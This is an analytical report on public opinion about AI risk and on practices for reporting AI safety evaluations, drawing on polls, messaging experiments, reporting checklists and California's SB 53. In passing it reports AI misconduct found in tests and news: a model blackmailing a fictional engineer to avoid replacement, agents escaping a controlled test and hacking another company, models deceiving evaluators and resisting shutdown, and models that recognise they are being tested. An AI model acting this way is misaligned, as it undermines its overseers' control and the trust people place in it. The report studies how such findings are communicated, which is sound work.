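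People in many other countries are less negative. Using Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, Stanford HAI found that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew in many of them between 2022 and 2025. Those surveys end too early to detect a turn like the American one. But a global survey in GZERO Media (2026) found in June that people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports the difference in its title.

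Developers publish the same system cards worldwide, so the documents alone can't explain why Americans are gloomier than Germans or Italians. News coverage might explain part of the difference, because most of the reports are in English and people in English-speaking countries may hear more about them.

### Concern, distrust and fear of catastrophe

Americans are even more negative about AI companies than about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same percentage thought they were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, which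 means many respondents must have attributed both good and bad motives to them.

Measured fear of catastrophe varies greatly with the question asked. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. The question doesn't separate how likely people think the outcome is from how bad it would be, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned. The result therefore doesn't establish Roser's natural reading that 73% believe there is such a risk.

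The numbers fall when pollsters ask about likelihood. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

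The figures fall further when people have to compare AI with other dangers. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% included AI, depending on the country, and between 53% and 65% included nuclear war. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). These surveys differ in date and sample as well as wording, so they don't measure the effect of wording exactly. Still, a journalist could find a real figure to support either a frightening story or a calm one.

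None of these questions measures whether people think models are getting safer. Someone could believe safeguards have improved a lot and still be more concerned than excited, because they expect to lose their job or think dangerous capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards. Someone else might be relaxed about AI because they have always thought chatbots were harmless, and have no opinion about any trend. Someone who distrusts the companies' leaders might still think public pressure is forcing the companies to make safer products.

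Trends in these answers can't replace the missing question either. Concern could rise by ten points because people think models have become more dangerous, or because they think the same models matter more now that their employer uses them.

The closest question comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey that asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose the developer, Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Since more than half gave no opinion on who should judge one model's safety, many adults probably have no settled view on whether safety is improving. A poll about the trend would need a "don't know" option and should probably ask separately about models that misbehave and people who misuse them.

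### Experiments on risk messages

Polls can show that opinion changed after an event, but experiments give better evidence of why. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested risk messages on 491 people in an online experiment in China in December 2025. Everyone read about a chatbot for health questions. Half read a text stressing its convenience and practical value, and half read one stressing wrong answers, missed warning signs and the danger of relying on it too much. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was general or specialised in medicine, and whether earlier users had found it better or worse than expected.

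People who read the risk message thought the chatbot was much riskier, by about one standard deviation. But on average, their attitude to using it and their intention to use it were almost the same as those of people who read about the benefits. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect on attitude of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The averages hide some variation. The most favourable attitude, 5.36 out of 7, came from people who read both the risk message and a description of a medical chatbot that had exceeded users' expectations. Liu and Zhang had predicted that a warning would make evidence of expertise matter more, and the attitude result fits that prediction. But the statistical evidence for the three-way pattern was only moderately strong.

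The experiment had no neutral message, so it can't show whether the warning raised perceived risk or the sales pitch lowered it. The participants also never used the chatbot, and 455 of them had already used AI for health information, so their habits may have been hard to change. With those limits, the result suggests that a story about a failed safety test could make people think AI is riskier without making them use it less, so rising use would not show that people had failed to take in a warning.

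*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that compared news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk with headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher. So headlines can change what people report believing, at least for the length of a survey.

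A longer argument can change some people's views more. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a roughly hour-long Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

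Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose by about six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
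|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This audience was very different from the general public. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them put the risk at about 50% or higher before it began. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that attendees may have felt some pressure to agree after hearing the case for danger. Without a comparison group, there's no way to separate the argument's effect from that pressure.

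It is still believable that newcomers' views shift more, because people who have heard an argument before have less to learn from hearing it again. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is consistent with this. When researchers gave AI experts articles about AI safety, their views shifted only slightly towards concern, and the data were too weak to show that the articles had any effect. Most people who see a headline about an AI test know little about the subject, so their views may change more easily than experts' views do.

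The experiment most relevant to evaluation news would have people read the same AI test result with or without its caveats, but nobody appears to have published one. The nearest studies vary something else. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, researchers varied whether briefing packets described AI in human-like terms, and added a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to society.

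### Checking the order of events

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger AI could pose to humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%. OpenAI had said its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. Leading AI companies called for slower development, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news.

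Americans had begun turning against AI before these events. The increases that Quinnipiac and Gallup measured had happened by March and May, and polls taken after the warnings show little further change on broad questions. The last row of the table uses a poll that the Associated Press conducted with the research organisation NORC, reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

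| Question | Before the warnings | During or after them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, late September |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, 17–20 September |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63%, February | 64%, October |

Reuters reported a "new high" in its headline, but the series only began in March, and the rise could be chance. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. The comparison between Pew and AP-NORC is rough, because 16% of people told Pew they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds.

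Events in September may have changed things that these questions don't measure, such as how often people think about AI or how much they fear losing control of it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings. Those warnings were partly evaluation news, since OpenAI's incident began in a test.

Earlier evaluation news fits the timing better. Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll came a month before Anthropic published the blackmail result for Claude Opus 4, and its March 2026 poll came soon after the clip of Daisy McGregor describing it had spread on X. So the blackmail story could have contributed to the 11-point rise. But Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% between the same polls. It's hard to see how a threat to a fictional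 engineer would make people worry about schools, so something broader was affecting opinion.

### Jobs, use, distrust and politics

Worry about job losses is the strongest rival explanation. In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 62% to 75%, the largest increase of any age group, and this group also had the largest increase in the share who saw AI as harmful. We would expect this pattern if fear about jobs was driving opinion, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other, since someone who dislikes AI may expect the worst from it in every area.

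Worry about jobs is common in other surveys too. In Balara (2026), a report on a Fox News poll, 56% of American voters said that AI mostly hurts job creation, and 63% said that it mostly hurts privacy. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* found that 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, a possible influence on people's ideas about AI that is decades older than system cards.

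Using AI doesn't seem to calm people much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who used AI daily were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. The share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, while chatbot use also grew. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. People who use a chatbot every day may find it useful and also see more clearly which parts of their job it could do.

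Distrust of AI companies was high before the latest test results, so it may affect how people interpret them. A person who thinks a company mainly wants power is likely to discount a good result from its own testers and believe a bad one. Verasight found that 43% of adults thought the regulations AI companies proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Nobody has tested whether people treat system cards with the same suspicion, but if they do, bad news will change their minds more than good news, even if journalists report both equally well.

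Politics explains some of the difference between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Only liberals became more worried, although both groups lived through the same test results, resignations and product launches.

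Democrats and Republicans may have followed different news, but political leaders probably also influenced their views. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. Rutgers found that in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. So which party views AI more positively can change within a couple of years.

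Politics can't explain the overall level of concern, though. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned.

Evaluation findings can also reach people through politics. When the advocacy group AIPI (2026) summarized the case for regulation, it included the argument that models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown "in controlled tests". Voters who hear this from a campaign or a candidate have received evaluation news, but would probably tell a pollster that they learned it from a politician. This makes it hard to separate the influence of tests from that of political cues.

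Pollsters could learn more by interviewing the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March and again in June or July. Interviewing them a third time and asking which AI stories they had seen could show whether those who had heard about the September warnings changed their views more than those who hadn't. Even then, the warnings might not explain the difference, because people who were already worried might have paid more attention to them.

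### Whether the concern is a mistake

Much of the public's concern about AI may be warranted. Dangerous capabilities are rising, AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in September 2026. A person who read every evaluation report in full, including the caveats, could reasonably be worried.

AI researchers are also worried, though less than the audience at Harvard. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* discusses the argument that a risk doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention if the outcome would be bad enough. It was partly a response to an editorial in *Nature* that called stories about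 AI doomsday "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss present risks. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about catastrophe did not make people care less about present harms, which weakens one practical objection to such stories.

The public's priorities also look fairly sensible. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. One might expect the reverse if dramatic stories about scheming models dominated public opinion. Although most people told Verasight they didn't know enough to say whom to trust about a model's safety, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

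If misreading were the main cause of concern, better-informed people should be much calmer. At the Harvard event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates beforehand as people who didn't. This is weak evidence, because the attendees chose to come and people can know the arguments for danger without knowing what the tests found. The researchers' median of 5% suggests that expertise may lower the estimate a good deal, but not enough to make concern foolish.

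A reasonable level of concern can still rest partly on false beliefs. People can be right to want stronger safeguards while wrongly believing that Claude blackmailed a real engineer. The opposite mistake is to believe that Anthropic's perfect scores ended the problem. The 2026 polls measured how worried people were, but not how many held either belief.

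## Which reporting practices reduce distortion

Developers and evaluators can prevent some misreadings by changing what they publish and how they word it. The best evidence comes from health press releases. News stories often repeated the caveats in these releases, and including caveats did not clearly reduce coverage. Reporting standards for AI tests are newer, and nobody appears to have tested whether they make the public's beliefs more accurate.

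### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. The first version covers only benchmarks and has 28 items in six groups. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28.

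| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
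| Performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts scored and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, short-term forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

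The checklist addresses reports that give a score without the information needed to judge it. Its main drawback is that it takes staff time just before a release, when teams are in a hurry, so McCaslin and colleagues supplied a three-page template. A developer can leave out details that might help an attacker if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement.

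*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. All three reports came out before the checklist, so the scores can't show whether it improves reporting. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

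Developers could close much of this gap by adopting each other's practices. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one of the three reports met the item partly or fully. On a virology test, for example, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

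The virology test also shows how a missing explanation can hide a trend. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. The test's creators recommend a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, and the creators published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so there is no sign of concealment. But if OpenAI had also noted that scores on the easier version might have reached a ceiling, readers would have had reason not to conclude that the two models were equally capable.

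Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to its chart of six tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison makes Gemini's results more worrying. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the added scores need a caveat too, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

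This comparison's three authors also helped write STREAM, so they have an interest in showing that it is useful, though they did send their assessments to the companies for comment. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed, but nobody appears to have scored the 2026 system cards in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records what developers disclosed about such tests as of November 2025, but it does not use STREAM's items.

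STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every item on the checklist and still have run a poor test. It also excludes attacks on safeguards and trials with human participants. The AAIMES Network (2026), a group of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated evaluations, but these also leave out safeguard tests, as well as agent tests and the interpretation of results. The stories about cheating agents, blackmail and terrorist plans came from those areas.

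### From a headline score to the exact test

The Evaluation Cards format from Reuel and colleagues, whose audit found so many missing settings, applies to benchmarks on any subject. Readers usually get a score as a model, a benchmark name and a number, such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The format replaces the benchmark name with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | In this example |
|---|---|
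| Family of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Collection that includes the benchmark | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 |
| Part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Scoring rule | Accuracy |

The 99.4% is therefore a score on the advanced part of one member of the MATH family. Before comparing it with another "MATH" score, a reader could check whether the two paths match. The last level of the path would also help readers interpret terms whose meaning changes, such as "attack success rate" in the two versions of Mitra's Gemma study.

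Each card also flags missing settings, differences in set-up and conflicting results, and shows how complete the benchmark's documentation is and whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. Readers can choose a research view or a policy view. The team based the format on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, partly to learn which details were essential to each kind of reader.

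Developers have little work to do because software fills in most of the card from existing sources, and a partly completed card is still usable. Reuel and colleagues argue that people have been slow to adopt forms that evaluators must fill in by hand. But a flag, like a gap in the audit, may only mean that the repository lost the setting, and a policy reader might take a card without flags as a sign that the model is safe. The interviews help show what professionals want from a card, but not whether other readers draw better conclusions from one. Researchers could test this by giving people the same score with and without its card and asking what they think the score shows.

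### Whether caveats cost coverage

Most people will never see a card or a checklist, so the most important caveat has to be in the sentence or chart that other people copy. Some coverage of Anthropic's blackmail study and METR's chart left out the same information that the organisations' own posts had left out.

The decisive caveat is the one that would most change a reader's conclusion if it were left out. For METR's chart, that is probably the success rate. For the blackmail test, it is that the model's only other option was to accept replacement. For a close comparison, it may be the uncertainty. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

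A press officer might worry that a caveat will make journalists lose interest. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) checked this in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, using 996 press releases from universities and scientific journals and 1,250 news stories.

| Subject of the caveat | Releases that got coverage: with caveat | Without | News stories with a caveat: release had one | Release did not |
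|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 63% | 47% | 46% | 10% |
| Health advice | 48% | 56% | 47% | 8.5% |

News stories were much more likely to include a caveat when the press release did. The effect of caveats on coverage is less clear. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect got more coverage, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 29 releases had a caveat about advice, and the confidence interval for the difference in coverage runs from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 12, so a substantial drop remains possible. Sumner and colleagues point out that if caveats became common, journalists might ignore them more often.

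The randomised trial by Adams and colleagues is better evidence on coverage, because the researchers chose at random which press releases to try to change. They suggested adding caveats, matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, or both. News outlets covered 55% of releases both with and without suggestions about matching claims. They covered 53% of releases with suggested caveats and 56% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

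Suggesting better-matched claims had a small effect on news headlines, which matched the evidence in 56% of stories, compared with 52% without the suggestion. Most of the improvement came from releases for which the researchers had suggested both better-matched claims and a caveat. Headlines matched the evidence in 62% of stories in that group, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three. A caveat in the release may make journalists more likely to keep an accurate headline, but the trial was too small to test the combination properly.

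Press officers accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes, which left the groups so similar that the trial could have missed larger benefits or a drop in coverage.

Publicity about the problem may also help. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from before and after the widely reported 2014 study of exaggeration by British universities. The share that overstated cause and effect fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015. The researchers were partly measuring the influence of their own work, and the sample was only 98 releases. The rate in 2011 had been about 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

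Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance. Bratton and colleagues explain why one should expect a smaller relative improvement in the news than in the releases. About 70% of stories overstated the claim when the release did, and about 15% did so when it didn't. If r is the share of releases that overstate, the share of stories that do so is roughly:

0.70r + 0.15(1 − r)

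If the share of press releases that overstate findings fell from 28% to 13%, the share of news stories that do so would fall from about 30% to 22%. Cutting overstatement in releases by about half would therefore remove only about a quarter of it from the news, and 15% of stories would still overstate findings even if no release did. This calculation assumes that the wording of the releases causes the difference in news coverage.

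These results should carry over to AI where reporters work from an announcement and copy its main claims. The leading AI companies have less reason than a university to fear losing coverage, because journalists will write about their new models anyway, but a small evaluator risks more. Caveats may be harder to write for AI tests. Press officers can reuse a sentence saying that observational studies can't prove cause and effect, but whoever announces an AI test has to work out which condition matters most. An evaluator that publishes dozens of similar reports could run its own trial by randomly putting the main caveat in the headline of some and in the text of others, then comparing the coverage.

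### One result at three lengths

Suppose a developer runs two models, Lark 2 and Lark 3, on the same 400 simulated office tasks. Each task gives the model a reason to leak a file that its instructions mark as confidential. Lark 2 leaks the file in 48 tasks and Lark 3 in 24. But in 120 tasks, Lark 3 writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, compared with 20 for Lark 2.

"New AI model leaks confidential files" and "AI leaks cut in half" would both have some basis in these results, and both would mislead. A single sentence can do better:

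> In simulated office tasks designed to elicit leaks, Lark 3 leaked confidential files 6% of the time, compared with 12% for Lark 2, but it also identified the situation as a possible test more often.

A chart caption has room for the uncertainty:

> Lark 2 leaked a confidential file in 12% of 400 simulated office tasks (95% confidence interval 9–15%), and Lark 3 did so in 6% (4–8%). Every task gave the model a reason to leak. In 30% of tasks, Lark 3 wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 5% for Lark 2, so its lower leak rate may not carry over to real use.

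A paragraph can explain how much the main limit matters:

> The developer ran Lark 2 and Lark 3 once on each of 400 simulated office tasks, with the same tools, instructions and grading. Lark 2 leaked a confidential file in 48 tasks (12%) and Lark 3 in 24 (6%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about two to ten, so it is unlikely to be chance. But Lark 3 wrote that it might be in a test in 120 tasks, compared with 20 for Lark 2. In the tasks where they did not write this, Lark 3 leaked in 22 of 280 (8%) and Lark 2 in 46 of 380 (12%), a smaller gap that could be chance. Either model may also have recognised a test without writing that it had. Because every task tempted the model to leak, these rates do not estimate how often either model would leak files in ordinary office work.

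The single sentence is too long for most headlines. An editor could still write "AI leaks files half as often in test it may have recognised", which omits the rates but keeps the setting, the comparison and the caveat.

### Repeating tests and admitting changes

Any claim about a trend requires running the same test on old and new models, which means extra runs. Tests also become less informative as models master them or learn the answers. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it keeps making its safety evaluations harder and moves beyond any that models pass perfectly. This helps find new failures, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. A developer can restore the comparison by running at least one older model on the new test and the new model on the old one. METR did something similar in January 2026, when it reported the doubling time under both its old and new task suites.

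Evaluators can keep a test informative for longer by keeping some of its questions secret. If a model does much better on the published questions than on comparable secret ones, it has probably learned the published ones. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that withholding a few questions won't be enough, because developers can generate training material that resembles the published questions.

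Test conditions also have to stay comparable. In a report on an unreleased model, SecureBio, which created the virology test, named the exact version and reasoning setting it used. It also adjusted other models' scores on two biology tests for questions they refused to answer. Two of those models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, a model with strong safeguards will score low even if it knows the material, and a later version that refuses less will seem to have learned much more biology.

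When evaluators change a method or find a mistake, as METR and Mitra did, readers need to know which earlier results it affects. A note beside the chart would reach more people than one in an appendix, though it would also embarrass the evaluators and perhaps lead to a bad headline.

Developers can also say before a test what result would change their minds, which makes it harder to move a threshold afterwards. They may object that they weigh many kinds of evidence and can't set a single pass mark. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk. Developers could revise the set later if they explained why.

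### Tests by competitors and outsiders

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. This partly addressed the problem that developers choose the tests for their own models. The mixed results also made it harder to name a winner. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user challenged them, but did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. On tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more. On the tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

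OpenAI warned that these were not exact comparisons and did not justify "sweeping claims". In one test, it replayed conversations that people had devised to break OpenAI's own models, so the Claude models might have done worse against attacks designed for them. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automated grader.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found reasoning models, including Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The article omits OpenAI's finding that the Claude models did worse than OpenAI's own, and that in one scenario the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off. Cross-testing produced more balanced results, but it didn't stop news coverage from leaving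 out differences between models.

OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it described GPT-5's improvements in the same post. OpenAI said the tests were fairly easy to run, so staff time may not be the greatest obstacle to repeating the exercise. Competitors have to agree to it, and they might be lenient with each other if each expects the other to publish next.

Government institutes and independent evaluators have less commercial interest in the result, but they usually need the developer's cooperation. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test in 2024 in which the American and British institutes had only limited time with the model before its release. A short test that finds no problem is weaker evidence of safety than a longer one that finds none. A report should therefore state how long the testers had, what access they got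 and whether the developer paid them.

### Objections to fuller and more cautious reports

Most people won't read a longer system card, but specialists can use its details to correct a misleading headline, as Reed and colleagues did with the virology scores. The extra length does no harm if the first sentence and main chart include the setting, rate, comparison and main limitation. The Canadian guidance recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer.

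A more serious worry is that strict standards will discourage companies from publishing. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open about biological tests, and said some others had published either no report for their main models or too little to compare. If critics score only the available reports, the most open companies will receive all the criticism. An index could avoid this by including every major developer and giving no credit for a missing report. Letting an independent body check sensitive details also removes one of the better reasons for secrecy.

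Cautious wording can also hide real danger. In health research, Adams and colleagues suggested using "may" for claims from observational studies and direct language for claims from experiments. By the same standard, GAO was right to state plainly that its investigators had obtained attack plans from four chatbots. Writing that chatbots "may be able to" produce such plans would have understated the finding.

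Many caveats, such as a note that testers had only a few days, make a result more worrying. The main risk is that a developer will attach caveats only to its bad results. Readers can check for this by comparing how carefully a report explains a caveat such as evaluation awareness after a perfect score and after an alarming one.

Adams and colleagues cite a related study in which caveats made scientists seem less confident without making readers less interested. That is encouraging for press officers, but less so for someone trying to warn the public, who might take a less confident warning less seriously.

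### What the law requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires some of these practices. The table shows how it applies to large developers of the most advanced models.

| Practice | Requirement in California |
|---|---|
| Publishing results with a new model | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |
| Giving settings, uncertainty and baselines | Encouraged as best practice, but not required |
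| Putting the main caveat beside the finding | Not required, though materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Repeating tests across versions | Not required |
| Explaining changes | Publish and justify material changes to the safety framework within 30 days, with no similar rule for individual tests |
| Using outside testers | State how far they were involved, even if they were not |
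| Explaining what is missing | Describe and justify redactions as far as possible, and keep the full text for five years |

A developer can use its system card to meet the publication requirements. The duty to summarise assessments covers only catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A test of everyday dishonesty would usually fall outside this definition, even if the press covered it widely.

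The EU AI Act imposes duties similar to California's, but they involve disclosure directly to regulators, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Regulators can examine details that would be unsafe to publish, but private disclosure does not by itself correct a misleading public claim.

In the United States, federal guidance on reporting is voluntary. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to analyze and report results as well as how to choose and run tests.

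Campaigners for stricter regulation argue that publication isn't enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the authorities may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a California policy report that cites the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence. The concern is reasonable because an outsider can't easily prove a summary is misleading without seeing the tests behind it.

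A voluntary agreement may lead to some outside checking. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord on AI safety practices that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The public will benefit directly only if the auditors publish what they find.
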